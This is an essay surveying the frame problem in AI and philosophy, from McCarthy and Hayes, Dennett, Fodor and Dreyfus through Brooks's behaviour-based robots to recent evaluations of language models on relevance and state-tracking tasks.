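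The trick works on a small scale too. If we record the colour and position of each of ten objects in a kitchen, we have twenty facts, and switching on the refrigerator changes none of them. If we also record whether each object is "fridged", meaning that it exists while the refrigerator is on, the same action changes ten facts out of thirty. With nine more made-up words that depend on the same switch, it changes 100 out of 120. The event in the kitchen is the same in each case, so whether "most things" stayed the same depends on which properties we count.

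This does not reopen the 1969 question because, as Shanahan notes, a logician can describe the effect on fridgeons briefly, with one definition that covers all the particles. The difficulty is in justifying the common sense law of inertia. The law works if the designer has picked sensible properties, and Fodor wanted to know what makes them sensible.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a very similar puzzle about induction in 1954. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two imply different colors for emeralds after t. Goodman showed that induction gives sensible results only with the right choice of predicates, and Fodor showed that the same is true of assuming inertia.

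But if the fridgeon argument is so close to Goodman's, the problem it raises is hardly special to AI, because it applies to anyone who learns from experience, including people. The similarity also separates Fodor from Dennett. Fodor called the frame problem "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference", that is, of all reasoning in which true premises do not guarantee the conclusion. Dennett had denied that it was induction in disguise. On his account, a robot could have exactly the right concepts and probabilities and still be blown up.

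Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, suggest that people do not think in terms of fridgeons because nothing follows from learning that a particle is one. If we learn that some food is refrigerated, we can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have further consequences. They admit that a silly concept can have plenty of consequences, as the concepts of astrology do, and add that evolution has mostly favoured roughly true theories. This is a plausible account of human habits, but it does not supply the general principle for choosing properties that Fodor was asking for, and Goodman's puzzle has no agreed solution either.

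### The logicians want their word back

McCarthy's comments on a 1982 version of Dennett's essay are now public as *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem and finding a more descriptive name for the general one. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "prediction problem". He also agreed with McDermott that formalising non-monotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" the narrow problem.

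The note dates from February 1985, a year before Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, in which a gun could become unloaded without cause. His verdict was therefore premature, though Reiter's work confirmed it in 1991 for fixed lists of actions and fluents.

McCarthy was much less confident about the general problem. Dennett had written that a walking encyclopedia would walk over a cliff, despite its knowledge of cliffs and gravity, unless it could find the right facts at the right time. McCarthy replied that an encyclopedia wouldn't even walk, because it also needs a mechanism that reasons from the facts to what to do. He said that no such reasoning program existed and that building one faced "poorly understood difficulties". He added that existing programs worked because people had debugged their collections of facts, and that adding new truths might lead the programs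 to false conclusions. He made a few corrections to Dennett's paper but agreed with almost all of it.

In July 1984 McCarthy (1984) had written in a similar spirit to John Haugeland, another philosopher interested in the problem. He asked Haugeland to keep proposing problems and to find the simplest examples that seemed difficult. He thought people kept writing programs with the same weaknesses partly because they lacked sharp challenges. Dennett's robots partly meet that request. Isotropy is harder to turn into a test that a program could pass or fail.

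Other replies were less friendly. Fodor had said the frame problem was too important to leave to "the hackers", and Sperber and Wilson report that Hayes answered, "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McDermott defended AI by appealing to the sleeping dog strategy and to the fact that people make errors too.

*Framing the frame problem*, by the philosopher Lormand (1990), is the most systematic attempt to separate the problems. It examines three philosophical versions: Dennett's problem of ignoring obviously irrelevant knowledge, Haugeland's problem of keeping track of important side effects efficiently, and Fodor's problem of avoiding "kooky" concepts such as fridgeon. Lormand argued that these resemble AI's frame problem only superficially and give no reason to look down on the standard attempts to solve it. He also thought slight variations on familiar AI techniques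 would easily solve all three.

Lormand's first claim fits the 1969 text well, which contains nothing about selecting knowledge. His second claim is more doubtful. He was close to right about side effects, at least in domains where a designer can write down the causal laws. As for Dennett's problem, an AI technique can certainly make a program ignore most of its knowledge, but it is harder to guarantee that the program will ignore the right things outside the situations its designer had in mind. McCarthy had already made this point about the programs he knew.

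### Is a limited search enough?

A robot that considers only the facts it stored in the past minute will be very quick. It may save its battery if it saw the bomb on the wagon thirty seconds ago, but not if it saw the bomb yesterday. Shanahan distinguishes the computational problem of keeping the work within bounds from what he calls the epistemological problem of how relevance gets into the system at all. Any arbitrary cut-off solves the computational problem, but not the epistemological one.

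Several researchers answered Fodor by pointing to heuristics, quick rules that usually give good results. In a 2010 essay, Samuels argued that thought can take little computation without being encapsulated, as long as heuristics usually pick out a substantial part of what is relevant. Fodor replied to arguments of this kind that they do not show where the search should stop, or why a search that stopped there would find the relevant facts.

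Sperber and Wilson took up both halves of that reply and asked whether Fodor's problem was "well posed in the first place". Fodor had described belief fixation as rational because it uses all the relevant and available evidence. They thought this was false of people. Suppose you are choosing dinner for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food and often praises a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so you buy veal. You don't recall her remark that good veal is impossible to find these days. Your choice was still reasonable, even though you used only some of the relevant evidence, as people always do.

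This objection exposes a gap in Fodor's reasoning. Isotropy means that *any* belief may matter, but it does not follow that a thinker has to take account of *every* belief that matters. If people do not manage this, cognitive science has no such feat to explain.

In their own proposal, information is more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and less relevant the more mental effort it takes to process. To someone with a lottery ticket, "You have won $500" is more relevant than a logically equivalent but convoluted sentence about square roots. Since the mind cannot know beforehand which information will be relevant, it starts with whatever is easiest to notice or recall. It continues while the results are improving and stops when they tail off. Several trains of thought compete for mental resources at any moment, so Hamlet should stop when another train of thought seems likely to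 achieve more.

This kind of search abandons some good ideas too early. Sperber and Wilson accept this and remark that most people have very little chance of making a scientific discovery.

Sperber and Wilson's proposal specifies where the limit falls, but it works only if what comes readily to mind tends to be what matters. For this they rely on evolution, learning and the way memory groups related facts, though they say they have no theory of memory of their own. Fodor could fairly reply that this moves much of his question into the organisation of memory. Even so, the question is better in that form, because psychologists can test which memories become active together.

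Fodor's comparison of everyday thought with science also drew criticism. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, objected that Fodor had credited ordinary common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia. If everyday thinking is far less impressive than that, computational models may be closer to matching it than Fodor thought. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* later defended the comparison but concluded that everyday thought resembles science in a somewhat different way from the one Fodor described.

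Other proposals divide the work among many parts of the mind. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, sketched a mind made of modules in which natural-language sentences combine the modules' outputs. A "supposer" generates new sentences, and the mind judges them using principles it already applies when deciding whether to believe what other people say. Carruthers suggested that this could all run with a manageable amount of computation.

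Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars based their reply on Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes work at the same time and compete to broadcast their results to all the others. No central process has to search everything the system knows. A process concerned with explosives would only have to respond when the current plan involved explosives. According to Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), they doubted that anyone had made a convincing case that the problem was insoluble. Techniques existed to handle the difficulty, whether it was a combinatorial explosion or merely a very long list of facts.

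Conscious Entities objected that the list is infinite, citing the deductions about wagon wheels. The objection is serious for any system that goes through a list, as R1D1 does, but a specialised process need not produce a consequence until something prompts it. It is harder to explain what makes the right process win the competition. An architecture with a workspace allows for an answer but doesn't supply one, so it has to come from design or training. Deise, in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, also started from Baars's theory and proposed that emotion does some of this selecting when people decide what to do.

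### What was only a quarrel about a name

McCarthy and Dennett mainly disagreed about who should get to use the term "frame problem". Both thought that the narrow question was distinct from the broad one and that nobody had answered the broad one. If philosophers had adopted the name "prediction problem" for the broad one in 1985, much of the argument about whether the frame problem was solved would not have arisen.

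Fodor and the AI researchers would still have disagreed after the change of name. Fodor held that no known kind of computation could do what people do when they decide what to believe. Pinker, Carruthers, and Sperber and Wilson thought that he had overstated what people do, and that computation could do what people actually do. This disagreement is about minds and machines, and part of it is still open. Samuels observes that researchers have argued both for and against the view that the mind is modular by appealing to how much computation thinking requires. Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* offers another account of how human thought avoids the frame problem. Heemskerk and Piccinini say in *Predication as Structural Representation* that, on Shea's view, concepts partly solve the problem and partly circumvent it.

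There was also a real disagreement about which thinkers face the problem. Shanahan formulates it as the question of how a set of sentence-like representations could capture relevance, which suggests that a thinker without stored sentences might not face it. Dennett thought the problem would confront anyone who asked seriously how thinking works, whatever the thinker was made of. He noticed that many of Dreyfus's complaints about AI were close to the frame problem, but he did not accept Dreyfus's conclusion that the whole approach was a mistake.

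## Did Dreyfus and the roboticists show that the problem rests on a mistake?

Dreyfus thought that the frame problem arises only for a thinker who stores facts and then has to work out which of them apply, and he denied that people think that way. If he was right, the relevance version needs no answer, much as nobody needs to measure the Earth's speed through an ether that doesn't exist. From the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that stored almost no facts and still found their way around offices. Some philosophers took the robots as a sign that Dreyfus was right.

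But showing that people don't work by sorting through stored facts would not be enough to show that the frame problem rests on a mistake. A system without stored facts would also have to be able to do what people do, or the same difficulty may reappear in the new design.

### Recognising a birthday party

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls that in 1963 he assessed the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of symbolic AI, and decided that they had unknowingly taken over a programme from philosophy. Hobbes had said that reasoning was calculating, and Leibniz had wanted a set of basic terms in which to express all knowledge.

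The German philosopher Martin Heidegger had attacked the view behind this programme that the world consists of bare facts, to which the mind adds values and uses. On that view, a hammer is an object of a certain shape and weight, plus the fact that people hammer with it. Heidegger thought that adding this fact, which is itself another bare fact, still left out most of what a carpenter understands, such as how the hammer relates to nails, to building things and to the skill of using it.

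Marvin Minsky expected that a few million facts about objects and their uses would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty was knowing which facts mattered at a given moment. Minsky suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames (different from the frames of the 1969 paper). A birthday party frame would list the facts that normally matter at a birthday party, with default values for each.

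Dreyfus replied that this starts a regress:

1. To use the birthday-party frame, the program first has to recognise that it is at a birthday party.
2. It can do this only from features of the scene, and it has to pick the telling ones. The candles matter, and the colour of the carpet doesn't.
3. Candles suggest a birthday only in some settings. In a church or a power cut they mean something else, so the program already has to know what wider setting it is in.
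4. To recognise the wider setting, it again has to pick telling features, and which ones are telling depends on a setting that is wider still.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dreyfus's name for this, "a regress of contexts", and notes that a classical AI researcher may expect the regress to end. It ends if the program at some level responds to a feature without first interpreting it. Dreyfus had seen researchers stop the regress in the 1960s and early 1970s by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they had decided beforehand which few features could matter. They hoped to extend the methods to ordinary life, but he found no case where they had succeeded.

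People stop the regress too, since they recognise birthday parties. So the argument counts against only one method, in which a program identifies every context by applying rules to features that other rules have selected. It can't show that no physical system could recognise a context.

Dreyfus turned to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain what people do instead. As someone learns their way around a city, the streets come to look different to them, so they don't look up facts about it. If a response turns out badly, they learn to distinguish situations more finely, and the next situation looks different again. Heidegger had similarly argued that a person absorbed in leaving a room goes out without experiencing the door as an object with a function. On this account, perception already picks out what is relevant, so a person has no neutral facts to sort through afterwards.

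### The robot that stole soda cans

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) blamed the frame problem on the decision to build intelligence out of symbols. A symbolic system can't rely on anything that nobody has stated. He knew of technical remedies but thought they brought problems of their own. Reiter published his successor state axiom a year later. Brooks proposed treating the world as "its own best model" instead, since it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot then has to sense the world in the right way and often enough.

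He called his design the subsumption architecture. The designer builds the control system in layers, and each layer connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. A newer layer can block the messages on a wire in an older one or replace them with its own, but each intervention lasts only two clock ticks. In most of the robots a tick lasted 0.04 seconds, so a layer that stopped sending lost control in less than a tenth of a second.

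His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with a stronger push for nearer objects. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. The second layer picked a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third looked for distant places and headed towards them. Neither had to plan a route around obstacles, because the lowest layer kept avoiding them.

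Herbert was more ambitious. It wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. According to *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, Jonathan Connell's MIT report on the robot, over 40 separate behaviours ran on 24 processors. Brooks describes how they combined to pick up a can:

1. A laser system, with a range of about 12 feet, found a can-like object and steered the robot until its arm was in front of it.
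2. The laser system did not tell the arm that a can was there. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels, and they started the arm moving when the wheels had stopped.
3. Sensors on the arm located the can, and the arm moved the hand until it had a finger on each side.
4. The hand closed whenever anything broke an infrared beam between the fingers.
5. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

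The behaviours exchanged no messages. Each reacted to what its own sensors picked up, including changes that other behaviours had caused. If a person put a can in the robot's hand, the arm would pull back as if the robot had found the can itself.

The tea-making robot stores the location of a cup, and when the cup moves, it has to register that the spoon moved too. Herbert, as Brooks describes it, kept no record of where a can was, so it had nothing to correct when someone moved the can. A robot like this avoids both the representation and inference versions of the frame problem by design, because it lacks the stored description that causes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia confirms that the logical frame problem doesn't feature in the daily work of researchers who build such robots.

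### Making the task bigger

Herbert avoided the relevance version for another reason. Its task was narrow enough for its designers to decide in advance what was relevant. They chose obstacles, can-like objects and the motion of the wheels, and built sensors and behaviours for them. Brooks describes no behaviour that would make Herbert leave a can alone because its owner kept pencils in it.

We can test whether a robot has escaped a problem by design or only because its task is narrow by broadening the task and seeing whether the problem returns. Toto, another robot from the same laboratory, had to travel to places that it couldn't sense from where it stood. It recognised landmarks such as walls, corridors and clutter. Each time it met a new one, an unused behaviour came to represent that place and formed links with the behaviours for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose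 a destination, activation spread along the links from the behaviour for that place and guided the robot there.

Brooks emphasised that Toto had no central map and that its "places" were active parts of the control system, not entries in a database. But Toto still kept something that stood for places out of sight. If someone cleared away the clutter at the end of a corridor, that part of the map would be wrong at least until the robot went back there. The updating problem returned on a small scale, because a robot can consult the world only as far as its sensors reach. Brooks didn't reject all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review of his work, quotes him as allowing "representations which are partial models of the world" while rejecting the traditional kinds.

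Sensing also comes too late for some purposes. Dennett's robot R1 could have seen the bomb coming out of the room on the wagon, but it needed to know before it pulled the wagon that the bomb would come too.

Brooks had often heard the objection that his method couldn't do a particular task. He answered that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but he admitted that people like him also seemed to be claiming that they would eventually solve the whole problem. His opponents had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple settings, while he had shown simple tasks in messy ones, and he acknowledged that his side relied on hope as much as theirs did to get from there to a full solution.

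He listed how to make a large number of behaviours cooperate as an unsolved problem, and the problem of relevance could easily return there. A fixed order of priority is enough as long as the same behaviour should always win. But suppose a robot should back away from an approaching person unless the person is holding out a can. The robot then has to tell the two situations apart, and with a wider range of tasks there will be many more such exceptions.

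The robots' bodies may also have contributed little to their success. Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed operating systems and databases as additional real environments for agents. A program in an operating system can check whether a file still exists instead of trusting an old record, much as Herbert could with its cans.

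### Dreyfus turns on his allies

The philosopher Michael Wheeler was more hopeful about robots like these. In a 2005 book he argued that cognitive science had inherited mistaken assumptions from Descartes and that a science closer to Heidegger was already emerging in laboratories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought the movement Brooks started was heading in the right direction. Wheeler still accepted representations if they were tied to action. For example, a robot might register that something on its left calls for a right turn, without storing the object's coordinates.

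In his review of that book, Dreyfus complained that Brooks's robots sidestepped the frame problem without solving it. He called Brooks's approach an important advance, but he said robots that respond only to fixed features are like ants.

Dreyfus reached the same verdict on Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that openly drew on Heidegger's ideas. Pengi played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. It represented roles that different blocks could fill at different times, such as the block close enough to kick, rather than keeping track of particular blocks. Dreyfus conceded that in one way Agre had understood Heidegger's point about equipment better than he had himself. But a rule fixed the response to each role, the program learned nothing, and its designers knew beforehand everything that could matter in the game.

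Brooks and Dennett later set out to build a humanoid robot, Cog. They wanted it to speak, coordinate its movements with its vision and explore. Dreyfus says that Cog achieved none of its goals, and he blames the assumption that human intelligence is on a continuum with that of insects. Dennett told him that the project had made some progress on every goal, though more slowly than expected, and had been short of graduate students. We can't tell from one project which of them was right. Dreyfus's objection to Herbert and Pengi doesn't depend on Cog, since their designs show that the possible cues were fixed. The objection also means that his own proposal would have to explain how a system copes when the same cue comes to mean something else.

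### Freeman's valleys

Dreyfus put his hopes in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described the brain as a dynamical system, one whose state changes according to its present state and its inputs. Such a system can have attractors, which are states it tends to settle into from many starting points. A ball released on hilly ground rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. In Dreyfus's reading of Freeman, past experience shapes the brain's attractors, and in a given situation the brain's activity settles into an attractor that corresponds to a way of responding. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Dreyfus describing this record of past significance as "a repertoire of attractors" and says that he regarded it as neither a representation nor an association.

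If the brain works like this, the frame problem might dissolve, as Dreyfus thought. Dennett's R2D1 ran out of time because it examined each irrelevant fact in order to ignore it. The brain would instead settle into a response the way a ball rolls into a valley, without examining the alternatives first. The same door could also lead to different responses depending on the brain's existing state, so a person who wants to leave would go through it and a person with a paintbrush would look for scratches. And since each outcome reshapes the valleys a little, the theory offers a physical basis for the kind of learning that Merleau-Ponty described.

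Dreyfus's account works best for situations that resemble earlier ones. But relevant facts can come from anywhere, as Fodor insisted, and past experience may not have linked an odd-tasting cup of tea to the roadworks down the street. For cases like this, Dreyfus said that our familiarity with how things behave allows us to "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". But the relevance version of the frame problem is the question of how we do this, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, he doesn't explain it.

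Wheeler called the hard part the "inter-context" frame problem. A specialised mechanism may cope well within one context, as Herbert did when collecting cans. It is harder to explain how a system switches contexts, for example when a fire alarm goes off and cans no longer matter. Wheeler proposed a system in which each component's effect partly determines, and partly depends on, the effects of many others. No central part would have to choose the new context, because a change anywhere could spread until the whole system had adjusted. This description may fit brains, but it also fits thunderstorms, and it doesn't explain why such a system would settle on leaving the building.

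### Papert's blue sky

Dreyfus's opponents had doubted his method from the start. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied to his early articles in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a year before McCarthy and Hayes published the frame problem. The memo is extremely rude. Papert remarks that his maiden Aunt Agatha held the same opinions about machines as Dreyfus and gave more honest reasons for them. But some of his arguments also bear on the later debate.

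Papert complained that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. For instance, Dreyfus had worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as though it could only check the items one by one. Search engines have since shown that Papert was right about this. Dreyfus later reasoned in a somewhat similar way when he took the trouble with Minsky's frames as a sign that the whole approach was seriously flawed. But by then he had a better argument, because the regress concerns how a program selects features in the first place, and a faster search doesn't help with that.

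Papert's other main complaint was that introspection doesn't show how a machine must work to get the same results as a mind, and shows little even about how our brains work. When he looked at a clear blue sky, for example, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. Similarly, the brain of a person who leaves a room without noticing the door may be doing a great deal of selecting and inferring. Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty described what skilled action is like for the person who performs it. Such a description can show a theorist what needs explaining, but it isn't a mechanism, and Dreyfus seems to have recognised this when he went to Freeman for one.

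Papert also criticised Dreyfus for judging all digital computers by the small machines of the time, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. The question of size came up again in the 1990s over neural networks. These consist of many simple units and learn by adjusting the connections between them. They don't store a list of sentences, so if Dreyfus's diagnosis was correct, one might expect them to be free of the frame problem. Some researchers did claim that networks could handle it easily.

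Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, disagreed. They considered using "intrinsic" representations, which behave like the things they represent because of how they are built. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, a toy spoon lying in a toy cup moves when the cup moves, without any rule about spoons. Neural networks looked promising because they spread each representation over many units, and the resulting structure might replace some of the rules that a logical system needs. But Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that networks could hold and process large amounts of complicated, structured information in this way, or that the existing demonstrations would scale up. They concluded that the problem was "no less serious" for networks than for classical AI. Haselager (1997), in *Cognitive science and folk psychology*, had already defended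 the "scruffy" side of classical AI, which relied more on collections of practical techniques than on a unified logical theory, against critics of its work on the frame problem.

Their argument is a doubt about scale, not a proof, so larger networks could overturn it. Dreyfus could also have replied that they still treated the problem as one about representations, an assumption he rejected. But if they were right about networks, eliminating stored sentences is not enough to remove the difficulty, and his diagnosis was at best incomplete.

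### What replaced the ether

Dreyfus gave good reasons to doubt that people get through the day by consulting a list of facts. But neither he nor his allies had a theory or a machine that could do what the list was meant to do, which was to pick out what matters in a situation nobody has prepared for. When physicists gave up the ether, by contrast, they had relativity, which predicted how light behaves, including the results of the experiments that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

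The robots did show that the frame problem can be avoided in some tasks. When the sensors can pick up the cues for a task, a designer can leave out the stored model, so there is no model to update. For other tasks, Dreyfus and Wheeler relied on sketches of how a brain might work. In 1997 Brooks wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it", and that building systems as robust as animals might take some fundamental change in thinking. Ten years later Dreyfus quoted the remark with approval in a paper on why Heideggerian AI had failed.

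## How did the debate end, and what do language models and robots add?

By the time Dreyfus quoted Brooks's admission in 2007, few people were still arguing about the frame problem, although nobody had answered the relevance version. AI was also changing its methods.

### Three collections, then quiet

The debate was busiest between 1987 and 1996. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, edited *The Robot's Dilemma* (1987), which included Dennett's bomb story, Fodor's fridgeons and McDermott's defence of AI. Kenneth Ford and Hayes edited another collection in 1991, in which Fetzer and Hayes disagreed about induction. Ford and Pylyshyn edited *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited* in 1996, and many of its contributors were making their second attempt at the problem. Some writers offered formal solutions to parts of the problem, and some said that the hard parts weren't the real frame problem. Many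 had come to think that heuristics could solve it only piecemeal, in special circumstances, and that AI needed nothing better because people manage in the same way.

AI began with logic for good reasons. Gryz recalls in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that by 1956 Newell and Simon had a program that could prove most of the theorems in the second chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. McCarthy hoped to extend logic to common sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), his project survives mostly in the specialism of knowledge representation. Much of the rest of the field turned to neural networks. People who train networks write no axioms about what actions do, so the 1969 question never comes up in their work.

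### One judge, twelve years apart

Shanahan wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem in 2004 and revised it substantially in 2016, so we can compare one well-informed person's verdicts. He didn't change his mind about the representation version, writing both times that the dust had settled. In 2004 he cited his own book, *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997), and in 2016 he added Lifschitz's history of the frame default.

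Shanahan became less hopeful about the relevance version. In 2004 he remarked that philosophers had written little about it lately, and he offered a compromise. Fodor's problem is fully serious only if thinkers have to be perfectly rational. If the theory of rationality allows for limited time and memory, a thinker may sometimes stop too early, as people do, and the computational theory of mind escapes the problem. Shanahan admitted that the compromise wouldn't work for analogy, which depends on connecting subjects that nobody had thought were related. He suggested that the brain might manage even this with an attention mechanism and a global workspace. He ended by warning against armchair speculation, since many people had once thought that the logical problem was a symptom of isotropy and couldn't be solved, and it had turned out to be solvable.

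Shanahan's 2016 text in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy omits both the compromise and the warning. He still thought that limited rationality excuses some mistakes, but he now agreed with Fodor on the main point, that it doesn't show where the limit should fall. He also gave much more space to Dreyfus and Wheeler. He seems to have found the philosophers' replies better than he once had, as no experiment had forced the change.

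Lormand, writing for an MIT encyclopedia in 1998, had been more dismissive, and repeated his view that the philosophers' versions of the problem were only superficially related to the original. A student's opinion of the relevance version could therefore depend on which reference work they read.

### Ways to close a controversy

Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), in *Scientific Controversies*, brought together essays on how disputes about science come to an end. Their main cases were public ones, such as the safety of nuclear power and the supposed cancer remedy Laetrile, so applying their ideas to a quarrel among logicians and philosophers stretches them a little. In the opening chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), Tom Beauchamp treated closure as an outcome, the termination of a controversy, and noted that a controversy can terminate short of the truth. Vallverdú (2005),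 in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, sets out Beauchamp's five kinds:

- *sound argument*, when one argument settles the matter by the standards of the science;
- *consensus*, when the parties accept some results as good enough, although no single argument was decisive;
- *procedure*, when someone follows a method laid down beforehand and treats the result as final;
- *natural death*, when people drop the question for newer ones;
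- *negotiation*, when the parties agree on an ending that suits them.

Vallverdú also mentions the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's idea that people can close a dispute by redefining the problem.

Vallverdú's own case is the sweetener saccharin. Although its chemistry had not changed, European governments that had banned it, partly to protect the sugar trade, allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar was scarce. Some banned it again between the wars. He also describes closure by imitation. Within 72 hours of the American ban on another sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, Sweden and Finland were preparing to ban it too, without having run their own tests.

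Sound argument ended the debate over the representation version, at least for fixed lists of actions. McCarthy and Hayes had stated what they wanted, and anyone who knows the logic can check that Reiter's axioms supply it. So it matters little that Shanahan and Lifschitz, who announced the success, had worked on the problem. A philosopher who repeats their verdict without checking the proofs is imitating, much as the Swedes and Finns did. The rest of the debate ended by consensus, as logicians broadly agreed that several formalisms were adequate, though they never settled on a best one.

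Engineers were best placed to judge the inference version, since they could see whether their programs finished in time. The sleeping dog strategy satisfied most of them. Thielscher later showed how logic could be similarly efficient for actions with definite effects.

Nobody could declare the relevance version of the frame problem closed. AI researchers could say only that their work no longer required an answer, and philosophers had no agreed test for one. Most AI researchers lost interest in the problem, while a smaller number of philosophers kept working on it. Dreyfus had tried to redefine it. McCarthy had tried to negotiate by offering a different name for the broad problem, but "frame problem" stuck. The remaining way to end the debate was a procedure for settling it, and for a long time nobody had one.

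### Ten facts and a library

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) proposes a test of both problems for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Oka argues that without shared scoring criteria, it is hard to tell when anyone has solved either problem.

In the frame task, the model is a guide in a city where ten things are going on. For example, children are playing in the square, mimosas are in bloom, the trains are late, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to get to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. A second part of the same prompt adds that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the delays now matter.

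Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two forms, and ran the prompt five times on each of the 13 set-ups. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models did far worse. Phi-3, the best of them, averaged 28.0, and Phi-1 scored zero every time. Training another small model, a version of Meta's Llama, to follow instructions raised its score from 5.4 to 27.8.

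The companion task concerned symbol grounding, the question of how symbols get their meaning for the system that uses them. Oka described an imaginary object called a "kluben", which was warm, soft, elastic and light-absorbing, and asked the models to make up a story and some emotions for it. Most models scored higher on this task than on the frame task. Almost any coherent answer would have been acceptable, so the higher scores may reflect fluency more than grounding.

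The marking has weaknesses. ChatGPT-4o marked its own answers along with the others, although Oka had hidden the models' names, and no people took the test for comparison. One of the six criteria is how well the model optimises the route, but nobody could judge that because the prompt contains no map.

A more serious problem is that Oka supplied the list of facts. Dennett's R2D1 ran out of time because it faced thousands of implications. With only ten, it could have examined every one and still reached the library. A good human guide might also ask whether the library is open on Mondays, which isn't among the ten facts. The relevance version of the frame problem is about how such a question comes to mind, and a model gets no specific credit for raising one under any of the six criteria.

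Still, the better models sorted the list sensibly and adjusted when the errand changed. No designer had written them a frame for library trips, of the kind Minsky wanted for birthday parties.

### Copying the world forward

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, stayed closer to the 1969 problem. They used puzzles about blocks, crates, trucks and the like from three existing benchmarks. A puzzle gives a starting state and a series of actions, and asks what is true afterwards or whether the actions are possible at all. ProRAC is a method for getting a language model to solve them:

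1. The model extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question.
2. For each action in turn, a fresh call to the model checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. The prompt describes in ordinary English what each action requires and what it does.
3. The model compares the question with the final state.

The method often helped a great deal, especially on a benchmark with puzzles of up to 19 actions. In one set of puzzles, called Mystery, GPT-4o's score on questions about the effects of actions rose from 45.5% to 91.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 52.2% to 100%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 23 such questions. But in a set about moving between locations, GPT-4o's score for tracking the whole state fell from 80% to 53.3%. Wu and Liu think this may be because those puzzles list every connection between locations, and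 the model had trouble picking out the relevant ones.

They then matched the mistakes to three old problems. The frame problem covered cases where an object changed although the action had nothing to do with it, or stayed the same when it should have changed. Their example of the ramification problem is a model that moves the top block of a pile to the table and misses that the block underneath is now clear. The qualification problem covered cases where a model didn't recognise that an action's preconditions held, or invented extra ones. They gave no counts, so we can't tell which kind of mistake was most common.

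The match with the frame problem is loose. Wu and Liu's prompts contain no frame axioms. Like STRIPS, they describe what actions require and do, and the model usually keeps the other facts unchanged. The mistakes have more to do with the inference version of the problem. ProRAC has the model rewrite every fact about the world after each action, so it can garble facts that the action didn't affect. STRIPS avoids this by leaving those facts alone. With forty facts and ten actions, the model must write 400 entries. If each has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 400 are right is about 67%. An agent that can write and run programs would do better to leave the record-keeping to a program.

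The match with the qualification problem is also odd because inventing a precondition is a mistake in a puzzle whose rules are complete, but often sensible in ordinary life. The caller in the 1969 example, for instance, would have done well to wonder whether the page was missing from the telephone book.

Wu and Liu acknowledge that their domains are toys but argue that models which can't reliably solve such puzzles are even less likely to succeed in the real world.

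That inference would hardly hold for people, since many who run a kitchen well would lose track of a 19-step puzzle about crates.

 The three models they tested also date from 2024, and newer ones are so much stronger that these error rates say little about them.

Wu and Liu think the same three problems matter for robots. A robot that used a language model to keep track of a kitchen could correct some copying errors by looking at the kitchen again, as Brooks's robots looked at the world instead of storing a description of it. But it would still have to decide where to look, which is the relevance version of the frame problem.

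### Does attention answer the question?

A system can succeed without anyone knowing how it found what mattered. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence. A model may answer correctly because it met similar questions in training, or because it hit on a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers, and then fail when someone rewords the question. They also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that a model can't reason because it was originally trained only to predict the next piece of text.

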